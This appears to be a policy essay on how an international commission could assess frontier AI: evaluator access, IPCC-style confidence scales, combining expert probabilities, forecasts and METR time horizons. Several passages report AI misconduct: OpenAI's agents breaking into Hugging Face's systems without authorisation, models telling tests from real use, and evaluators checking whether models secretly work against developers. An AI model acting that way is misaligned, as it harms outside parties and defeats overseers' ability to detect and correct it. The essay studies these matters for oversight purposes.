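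On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive unreleased models, training data and source code, depending on what each evaluation requires. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

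OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence for a conclusion. Under a further restriction quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

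Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. She says that employees help outsiders find what they have missed, which is harder if the company approves the employees first. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

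A Commission could learn a lot from these evaluators, but it could not check their conclusions in the usual way. If Apollo reported that a safeguard worked and OpenAI withheld the evidence, the Commission's experts would have to trust Apollo or leave the finding out. Alternatively, a few of the experts could read the evidence under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it supported the finding. Readers would then have to trust those experts, some of whom might work for competing companies.

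The Commission could at least set conditions for citing confidential work. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, enough access and freedom to publish. The Commission could ask each evaluator to state how it met these requirements, who paid for the work and what the company had removed from the report. It could also give less weight to reports that needed the company's approval.

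These arrangements cover only American companies. Outsiders can study some Chinese models more freely because the developers have released them for anyone to run. All four models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* came from Chinese companies, and the researchers needed no special access to find the leaked questions. However, outsiders cannot learn from a downloadable model how its developer uses more advanced systems internally, or what the developer's own safety tests found.

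### Whether reviewing the evidence is enough

A body that only reviews research can still fill some gaps. It can find relevant studies in fields whose researchers seldom read one another's work, notice that the studies measure different things, and explain why their results conflict. The Danish and American findings on jobs would be good to compare in this way. Reviewers can also tell funders which missing studies would matter most.

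But funders and researchers may not respond. According to the LessWrong count, a known safety organisation or funder supported five of nine safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth now comes from researchers without such support, who choose their own subjects. Many can study interpretability with a downloaded model and a computer. Righetti's suggested trial of whether AI helps novices make biological weapons needs laboratories, volunteers, security precautions and official permission, so few researchers are likely to attempt it just because an international report called it important.

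Someone would have to commission that trial, along with replications of important preprints and studies in countries that researchers have neglected. Money would not close every gap, since economists need time to observe how AI affects whole economies, and studies of how people use AI depend on companies' data. Governments might have to require companies to share those data, because the evidence dilemma makes it risky to wait for voluntary sharing.

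A Commission that paid for research would have an interest in defending the results, and critics could accuse it of choosing researchers who would give the answers it wanted. It could avoid most of these problems by writing the research question and letting a separate organisation, such as the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed, choose the researchers and publish whatever they found. The Commission's experts could then judge the study by the same rules as any other.

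## How experts who disagree reach a joint finding

Experts can read the same studies of AI and still disagree about what they show. A Commission on Frontier AI would have to turn their views into joint findings that governments could use, without hiding how much the experts disagreed. The IPCC has developed rules for this over more than 30 years, and its critics have identified several ways those rules can fail.

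### From outline to approved summary

An IPCC report begins with a meeting of experts who draft an outline for governments to agree on. The IPCC's rules (2013) require authors to identify competing views with significant scientific support and give the arguments for each.

Outside experts then review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. Every chapter has two to four review editors, who may not write or review it. They check that the authors consider all substantive comments and that the text reflects genuine controversies. When the report is complete, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' written replies, so readers can look up whether anyone raised a particular objection and how the authors answered it. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change drew 78,007 comments.

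Governments "accept" the long chapters, which means they consider the text comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated each line. They "approve" the short summary for policymakers line by line, while the lead authors check that it stays consistent with the chapters. The biodiversity body IPBES makes the same distinction.

The book chapter *Politics of approval* describes the approval session as governments' last chance to control how a report is interpreted. They sometimes use it to remove facts they dislike. In 2014, governments could not agree on figures showing emissions by country income group, and the figures were dropped from the summary but kept in the full report (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014, *Political implications of data presentation*). In return for such concessions, scientists get a text that every participating government has agreed to, and a minister cannot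 easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegation approved.

The UN Panel has given up this advantage. At a United Nations press briefing in July 2026, Bengio said that people who had seen the political wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. He argued that truth and preferences are different things and that mixing them distorts the truth.

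According to Bommasani, the IPCC's authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through argument. They do not vote. If they cannot agree, the lead authors must record any view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus but consider scientifically or technically valid. Review editors must ensure that an annex describes any significant remaining differences. If the people responsible cannot agree whether a passage contains an error, the IPCC can publish a "contested erratum", which explains the allegation and leaves the question to a later assessment.

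Voting would be quicker, but a vote count shows only how many governments supported a statement, and readers need to know how good the evidence for it is. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed two-thirds votes by governments, arguing that an AI panel would cover more subjects than a traditional scientific panel and that the General Assembly decides important questions this way.

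### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors describe the strength of their findings on two scales. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how to use them.

The first scale measures confidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge their level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", without a set formula. Confidence reflects how well supported they judge a finding to be, so "high confidence" does not correspond to any particular probability.

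The second scale measures likelihood, and each term on it has a numerical range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors who call an outcome "likely" mean that its probability is at least 66%. They should normally give a likelihood only when they have high confidence in the finding. When the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that instead. They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know, because the phrase means that the probability is around 50%. Whichever scale they use, the chapter must explain how they arrived at the rating.

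The IPCC's system of confidence and likelihood terms is less precise than it looks. Khanna and Mastrandrea find that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than a process others could replicate. Readers also misunderstand the terms. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por found that volunteers tended to read the likelihood terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They recommended printing the numbers beside the words, which a Commission could easily do.

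### Rating a claim about AI

The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The word "may" is not on the likelihood scale. A member who thought the probability was 0.1% and another who thought it was 60% could both accept the sentence, so it is easy to agree on but not very informative.

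To apply the IPCC's system, the members would first have to define "catastrophe" and choose a period, such as the next ten years. They would then have to split the claim into a cause and an effect, because Mastrandrea and colleagues advise rating the two separately.

The cause is that capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks. Several kinds of evidence support this. Test scores have risen quickly, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and there are still no reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. The members might reasonably describe the evidence as robust and their agreement as high, and express high confidence in the finding.

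The effect would be a catastrophe caused by the gap. No such catastrophe has happened, so the evidence consists mainly of laboratory experiments, arguments about how events might unfold, and smaller incidents. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was too little evidence to tell whether or how the capabilities and tendencies of today's models would become dangerous. The members might call this limited evidence with low agreement, in which case they should not give a likelihood.

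The rewritten finding might say: "AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing their risks (high confidence). This gap could lead to a catastrophe within ten years (limited evidence, low agreement)." The members might choose different ratings, but any rating would commit them to more than the original did. They would have to show that the evidence for the first sentence was robust, and lower its confidence rating if safeguards began to catch up. In the second sentence, they would openly tell governments that experts disagreed.

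If the members called a catastrophe "likely", they would be claiming a probability of at least 66% and would need strong evidence. Calling it "unlikely" would also be a substantial claim, because it would rule out probabilities much above a third. It might also mislead readers, since many would find the word reassuring even if the members meant a 30% chance.

Ratings would also make findings easier to judge later. Bengio and colleagues stated without a rating that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One could argue that the statement still holds because the agents did not permanently escape OpenAI's control, or that it was wrong because they did things nobody had authorised. If the statement had defined loss of control and given a period and a level of confidence, readers would know how far the breach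 should change their view of the report.

### What the members have agreed to

The UN Panel's July report represents a "broad consensus" of its members, and no member has to endorse every point. This lets 40 people publish a report on seven domains without negotiating every sentence, but it also lets a member reject an important finding without readers learning which one.

Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, described the report differently at the July briefing, calling it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all the members agreed. The two descriptions cannot both be exactly right, because the disclaimer is necessary only if some members do not accept every finding, and in that case parts of the report go beyond the minimum. Governments could tell which findings had unanimous support if the Panel marked them.

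The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the rules for the first edition of the Safety Report, instructs the chair and secretariat to seek consensus among the advisers whom governments have nominated. If the advisers still disagree, the chair decides. Those who object to the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice updated in July 2025, still said the report could note dissenting views.

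This procedure makes it harder for one adviser to weaken a finding, while giving that adviser a fair way to object. But the rules, unlike the IPCC's, do not require the writers to publish or answer reviewers' comments. No one fully endorses the result either, because the 2026 edition's disclaimer covers individual contributors and the chair as well as governments.

The rules also tell the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, as they do in the section on jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect AI to have modest effects on employment, while others expect wages and employment to fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. They trace part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. This explanation is more useful to a finance minister than a forecast halfway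 between the two views, because the minister can watch which assumption turns out to be right.

### Combining several probabilities

Experts who do give numbers also have to choose among several ways of combining them into one estimate. For example, three experts might put the probability of some AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%.

The mean of the three experts' estimates, 1%, 10% and 50%, is about 20%. The median, the middle estimate, is 10%. A third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/891, and its cube root is about 1/9.6. This "geometric mean of odds" corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

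The differences become larger if the most sceptical expert says 0.01% instead of 1%.

| Method | Estimates of 1%, 10% and 50% | Estimates of 0.01%, 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 2.2% |

The mean hardly changes, because it depends mostly on the highest estimate. The geometric mean of odds falls by three-quarters, so one very confident sceptic can greatly reduce it, and an expert who answered 0% would reduce it to zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so it would stay at 10% even if the most worried expert went from 50% to 99%.

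The "consensus" on the probability of a catastrophe depends on how the experts' estimates are combined. The same estimates can give 20% using the mean, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and 9% using the geometric mean of odds, which is "very unlikely". A government that multiplied the probability by the size of the loss would find that the mean justified more than twice as much spending on prevention as the geometric mean of odds.

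The best way to combine experts' probabilities depends partly on why the experts disagree. If each relies on a different theory and we have no idea which is right, the mean makes sense, since each expert is equally likely to have the right one. If each has a different piece of the evidence, combining odds may work better. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. They averaged the forecasts on a scale based on odds and then moved the result further from 50%. This was more accurate than several common methods. The researchers could check those forecasts against what happened, but nobody can test which method works best for AI catastrophes.

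A Commission could avoid relying on a single method by publishing all the estimates. A government that hears only "about 10%" cannot know whether the three experts agreed or whether one of them put the chance of disaster at 50%.

### Delphi and Cooke's method

The methods above combine the experts' first estimates. Delphi, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets experts revise their estimates. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. They do not know who gave which answer, so a junior researcher can disagree with a Nobel laureate without embarrassment. The organiser usually stops after a few rounds and reports the median and the spread.

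*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The range narrowed considerably over five questionnaires, but no such attack took place, so nobody knows whether the experts moved closer to the truth or only to one another.

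*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed later studies that used questions with known answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that met and talked, they did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. These results are encouraging, although many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions.

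The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown good judgement. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer perhaps ten test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, they give a best estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. An expert whose ranges contain about nine of the ten known values scores well for accuracy. Narrow ranges also improve the score, so experts cannot do well just by making every range very wide. Experts who fall below a minimum accuracy may get no weight.

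If the test scores gave the three experts above weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, from the least to the most worried, their combined estimate would be about 9%. With the weights reversed, it would be 33%.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that had used the method, which Cooke developed, so the evaluation was not independent. They calculated the experts' weights from some of the test questions and tried them on the rest. On a measure that combined accuracy with narrow ranges, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. Most of the benefit came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were somewhat more accurate.

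For AI, the organisers could ask experts to predict next month's test scores or the number of reported incidents in a given period. But an expert who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into catastrophes. A Commission could still use these questions to identify badly overconfident experts, though it would have less reason to trust the precise weights based on their answers.

### Whether consensus favours mild findings

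*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the search for agreement had led the IPCC to emphasise expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. Its main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The previous report had given an upper figure of 88. The new range left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow much faster into the sea, because models could not yet represent it. The summary mentioned the omission, but a reader who looked only at the numbers could easily have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

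*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) found that climate scientists had underestimated several changes, and suggested that scientific culture was a cause. Scientists value restraint and risk more embarrassment when a dramatic prediction fails than when a cautious one does. They may therefore demand stronger evidence for an alarming claim than for a mild one, even without pressure from officials or companies.

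The IPCC has also overstated danger. One chapter of a 2007 report warned, without good evidence, that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. Governments had accepted that part of the report without debating each line. Brysse and colleagues describe a tendency to understate danger, which may not hold for every consensus.

Ressa's account of the UN Panel's work fits their argument. She said in July that with 40 scientists from different backgrounds, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings require the most evidence and negotiation. Severe risks from AI are among the most contested subjects, so a finding about them would need more evidence and negotiation than one about productivity. This is consistent with Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the July report paid too much attention to catastrophic risk, because a panel can discuss a danger at length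 and still describe it more mildly than many of its members would.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discussion. They also encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes, since a very harmful one can deserve attention even if it probably will not happen.

Research on sea level shows how this can work. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used Cooke's method to combine the judgements of 22 experts. Under high emissions, their combined 90% range included a rise of more than two metres by 2100, over twice the upper figure in the IPCC's 2013 report. In 2021 the IPCC's summary stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out under very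 high emissions. Governments had approved that summary line by line, so a consensus process can report an unlikely disaster if its authors decide to include it. But the statement came 14 years after Oppenheimer and colleagues' 2007 criticism, and a commission on frontier AI may not have that long.

### How a panel can manufacture agreement

Experts may also present more agreement than they have. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty describes how American geneticists in the 1950s had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They disagreed about how harmful radiation was, but worried that the public would lose confidence in them if they admitted how much they disagreed.

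Members of an AI panel would face the same temptation. The results of the threshold experiments give those who want governments to act a reason to understate their uncertainty. Those who want to avoid regulation could insist on a vague sentence and call it the consensus.

A panel's size can also exaggerate how much agreement there is. When the UN Panel's 40 members endorse a sentence about deception by AI models, the specialists in children's rights and space radiation are mostly trusting their colleagues. The members who can judge the evidence for themselves may be few, and they often rely on the same small set of studies. For example, the UN Panel and the Safety Report both use METR's estimates to describe how quickly AI agents are taking on longer tasks. If METR's method were flawed, both reports would repeat the error, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the estimates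 are right.

Publishing dissents would show readers when some experts considered a finding too mild or too strong. But one stubborn member could get as much attention as the other 39, and companies or governments could quote the dissent whenever it suited them. The IPCC tries to prevent this by recording only scientifically valid views, but its authors decide which views qualify, and they may judge their critics harshly. A Commission could instead state how many members held each view and summarise their reasons. Anonymous estimates would let members who work for AI companies give a high figure without having to explain it to their employers.

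### The dispute over apocalyptic language

The UN Panel's members discussed how to talk about extreme risks at an event in New York on 21 September 2026. Joëlle Barral made her remark about fear in response to a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had reported a belief among developers that AI "could kill us all" by 2030. A former Google DeepMind engineer had suggested that it might already be too late to prevent human extinction.

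The Straits Times reports that Ressa objected to a debate in which AI either kills everyone or hardly matters. She thought the truth was more nuanced and that the argument was turning into ideology. Bengio wanted people to distinguish what scientists know about the risks from what they can "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree. He pointed out that if one side shouts, the other side can shout too. He called for a rational discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

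Bengio's distinction would let a panel report a severe possibility without presenting it as an established fact. In the Hugging Face breach, the finding is that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the extrapolation is that more capable agents might do something similar and resist every attempt to stop them. A report could put these statements in separate paragraphs, explain the assumptions that connect them, and give the range of probabilities that members assign to the extrapolation.

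Objecting to someone's tone does not settle whether they are right. Coxon's "could" is as vague as the "may" in the UN Panel's own warning about catastrophic outcomes, and the two sentences are compatible. The main differences are that Coxon gave a date and specified the catastrophe. Scientists who dislike such language might be correcting an exaggeration, or they might have the preference for undramatic statements that Brysse and colleagues described. It is unclear from the September remarks which explanation applies, because the members criticised the rhetoric without giving probabilities of their own.

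Members could each give, in a short anonymous questionnaire, their probability that AI will kill most of humanity by 2030. If nearly all of them answered well below 1%, governments would have a good reason to discount Coxon's warning. If a quarter answered 10% or more, the warning would be much closer to expert opinion than its critics suggested.

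## How to assess a future that experts cannot predict

A survey of the Commission's experts could show governments how much the experts disagree about the future, but not which of them is right. Governments may have to act on some questions before anyone knows the answers, so the Commission would need ways to advise them that do not depend on correct predictions.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A large earthquake in Tokyo is an ordinary risk. Nobody knows when the next one will hit, but seismologists have long records of past earthquakes and broadly agree on what causes them, so they can estimate how often large ones occur, and engineers can decide how strong to make a building. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the right model of the future or on the probabilities of different outcomes. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts policy decisions about AI in this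 category and presents five scenarios to inform them.

In a large survey of AI forecasts, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the other half from disagreement between experts.

Climate scientists have an easier task. Their models all start from the same physics, such as how carbon dioxide traps heat, and scientists can test the models against more than a century of thermometer readings. But they cannot predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit, because that depends on policy, technology and economic growth. The IPCC therefore calculates the warming that would follow from each of several emissions pathways, without saying how likely each pathway is. In 2021, its best estimates of warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.4°C on the lowest pathway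 to 4.4°C on the highest.

Forecasts of AI also depend on human choices, including how much companies invest and what governments allow, but AI researchers have no equivalent of the physics. The nearest thing they have is "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as developers use more data, more computing power and larger models. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) point out that these are patterns in past data and may not continue. Scaling laws also predict only how well a model will perform, not what people will do with it. And developers now use AI to help build its successors, which could change the trend that forecasters are extrapolating.

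### Forecasts two decades apart

Two groups published forecasts in 2026 of when very capable AI will arrive, and their dates differ by more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses humans. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of AI experts and, separately, "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

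| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| When | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Milestone | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | AI on the market that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Forecast | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median date 2050 |
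| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | The median date assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100 |

The panel's forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. An expert who held all the median views would put the chance of reaching it at about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival this century, with a median date of 2047.

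The AI Futures Project's milestone requires more ability, because AI must beat the best experts. The panel's milestone also requires a product on the market at a reasonable price, so a company could reach the AI Futures Project's milestone internally before anyone reached the panel's. That might explain a gap of a few years, but probably not one of two decades. Still, it would be wrong to average the two dates, or to conclude that experts moved their forecasts from 2050 to 2027 over the summer, because different people answered different questions and the panel answered before some important evidence came out.

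That evidence was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before and attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is the source of the AI Futures Project's forecast, call the report the biggest single reason for their new dates. They expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Their methods gave median dates for this from February 2027 to mid-2028. They warned that they had worked quickly and might have made errors.

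Both groups had underestimated progress in 2026. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. In August, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the project inferred from METR's report three months later.

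The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, reports that at the start of 2026 the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a government that tied its laws to these dates would have had to rewrite them several times in a year.

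### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If a system can handle tasks of length H₀ today and the length doubles every d months, then after t months it can handle tasks of length

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

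UN Panel members serve for three years. If the length doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in that time. If it doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold. A three-month difference in the doubling time therefore changes the result by a factor of almost 15.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the members took office, could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. The table applies both growth rates to these figures and counts 167 working hours as a month.

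| Task length in February 2026 | February 2029, doubling every 7 months | February 2029, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 month | 15 months |
| 12 hours | 2.5 months | 3 years |
| 66 hours | 14 months | 17 years |

By the end of the members' term, AI might handle software projects that take a person a month, or much of a career. Even this range assumes a constant doubling time. One of the measure's creators, writing for METR (2026), notes that the AI Futures Project's model lets the doubling time shorten, and that changing this assumption alone can move the projected date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

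### What the trend leaves out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which METR calls a time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, according to the curve. An AI usually finishes them much faster than a person.

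The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score the results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Other work can be far harder for AI. According to the January note for METR, time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Doubling the time horizon also does not double how much work AI can take over, according to the same note.

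A 50% success rate would be useless in a hospital but might satisfy a hacker who can try again. If each attempt were like a coin toss, a hacker who made five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. But when METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its limit, the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so trying again would have helped only with the rest.

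*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

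Data from inside AI companies show an even larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take employees about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This is partly because employees know their own projects and work faster than the outsiders METR timed.

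A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI would close it in 20 to 35 months if its performance on real work improved as fast as the benchmark. But Naam found that the figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October. The trend is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at software, but much weaker evidence about when it will be able to do a particular job.

AI's effects on society also depend on how people use it. The UN Panel's members point out that electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. Malcolm Murray, one of the Safety Report's writers, expects similar inertia to slow AI's effects, HotNews.ro reports. Some harms may come sooner, since a criminal can use AI to find a weakness in a bank's software without waiting for an industry to reorganise.

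### The evidence dilemma

The UN Panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make important decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. The Safety Report gives more weight to the risk of acting too early. It warns that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but also that waiting may leave society unprepared.

If a government takes two years to turn a finding into law, the growth rates above imply that the tasks AI can complete may become 11 to 64 times longer over that period. The law could then address a system that hardly anyone still uses.

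The UN Panel's members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". They recommend testing AI on realistic tasks, developing methods for examining what happens inside models, and continuing to monitor systems after release. These measures would provide evidence about existing systems sooner, but not about systems that nobody has built, so a forward-looking assessment also needs other tools.

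### Scenarios without probabilities

In 2023, Ho and colleagues found that a map of AI's possible development was lacking. Scenarios can provide one without predicting which possibility will occur. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, began by listing 25 factors that could shape AI's development. It compares this step to work on the pathways that the IPCC uses.

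Hobbs and colleagues wrote four scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls, and AI can do many tasks that take people hours but needs a lot of help. In the second, progress slows, and AI handles clearly defined tasks that take hours or days. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI can do many professional tasks that take a month. In the last, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses humans at mental work. The experts they consulted could not rule out any of these, and the paper deliberately gives no probabilities.

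A finance minister could use the scenarios to test whether a budget that relies on income tax would work in each future. Officials who have planned for only one future may find that their plans fail in the other three. The British government wants its departments to use scenarios in this way. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the government's science office (GO-Science), presents five scenarios as a shared baseline for testing policy and stresses that they are not predictions. They range from slower-than-expected progress to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

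The minister still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each scenario. A reader who sees four scenarios without probabilities may assume they are equally likely, or that the truth lies in the middle. Climate scientists have had a similar problem, because many readers took the highest emissions pathway for the expected future. But the IPCC can at least calculate how much warming each pathway would cause, while nobody can calculate how many cyberattacks would follow if AI progress continued at its recent pace.

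Scenarios can also go out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, so their first scenario assumes AI stays at roughly the level it had reached by then. By the following spring, METR's estimates had reached the limit of what its tests could reliably measure, about 16 hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

### Findings that begin with "if"

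Experts who disagree about when AI will reach some level of ability may still agree about what would happen if it did. Suppose one expert sees a 5% chance that AI will soon be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and another sees a 60% chance. Both think that if AI gained this ability, there would be a 50% chance of a serious attack within a few years. Their overall estimates for an attack by this route are 2.5% and 30%, which look irreconcilable. A conditional finding would report the 50% on which they agree. If a trial later showed that AI had this ability, governments would already know how seriously to take the result.

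METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach in a small pilot. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if tests of AI's research ability produced various hypothetical results. One aim was to find where the forecasters disagreed most.

Conditional findings are less helpful when experts disagree about the consequences as well as the date. Some researchers think AI that could automate AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. The condition also has to be something people can check. People would disagree much less about whether "half of the novices in a supervised trial complete these steps" than about whether "AI becomes dangerous", which is too vague to be useful.

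### Warning signs agreed in advance

Once experts have agreed on a warning sign, someone can watch for it. Governments could decide beforehand how to respond if it appeared, so that they would not have to negotiate a response in a crisis. Because governments would choose the response, the Commission would not be prescribing policy.

Anthropic has tried something similar. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI) describes a threshold the company set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal, and its own AI development easier to monitor, before it reaches that threshold. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check.

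After examining internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, just short of double. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line already.

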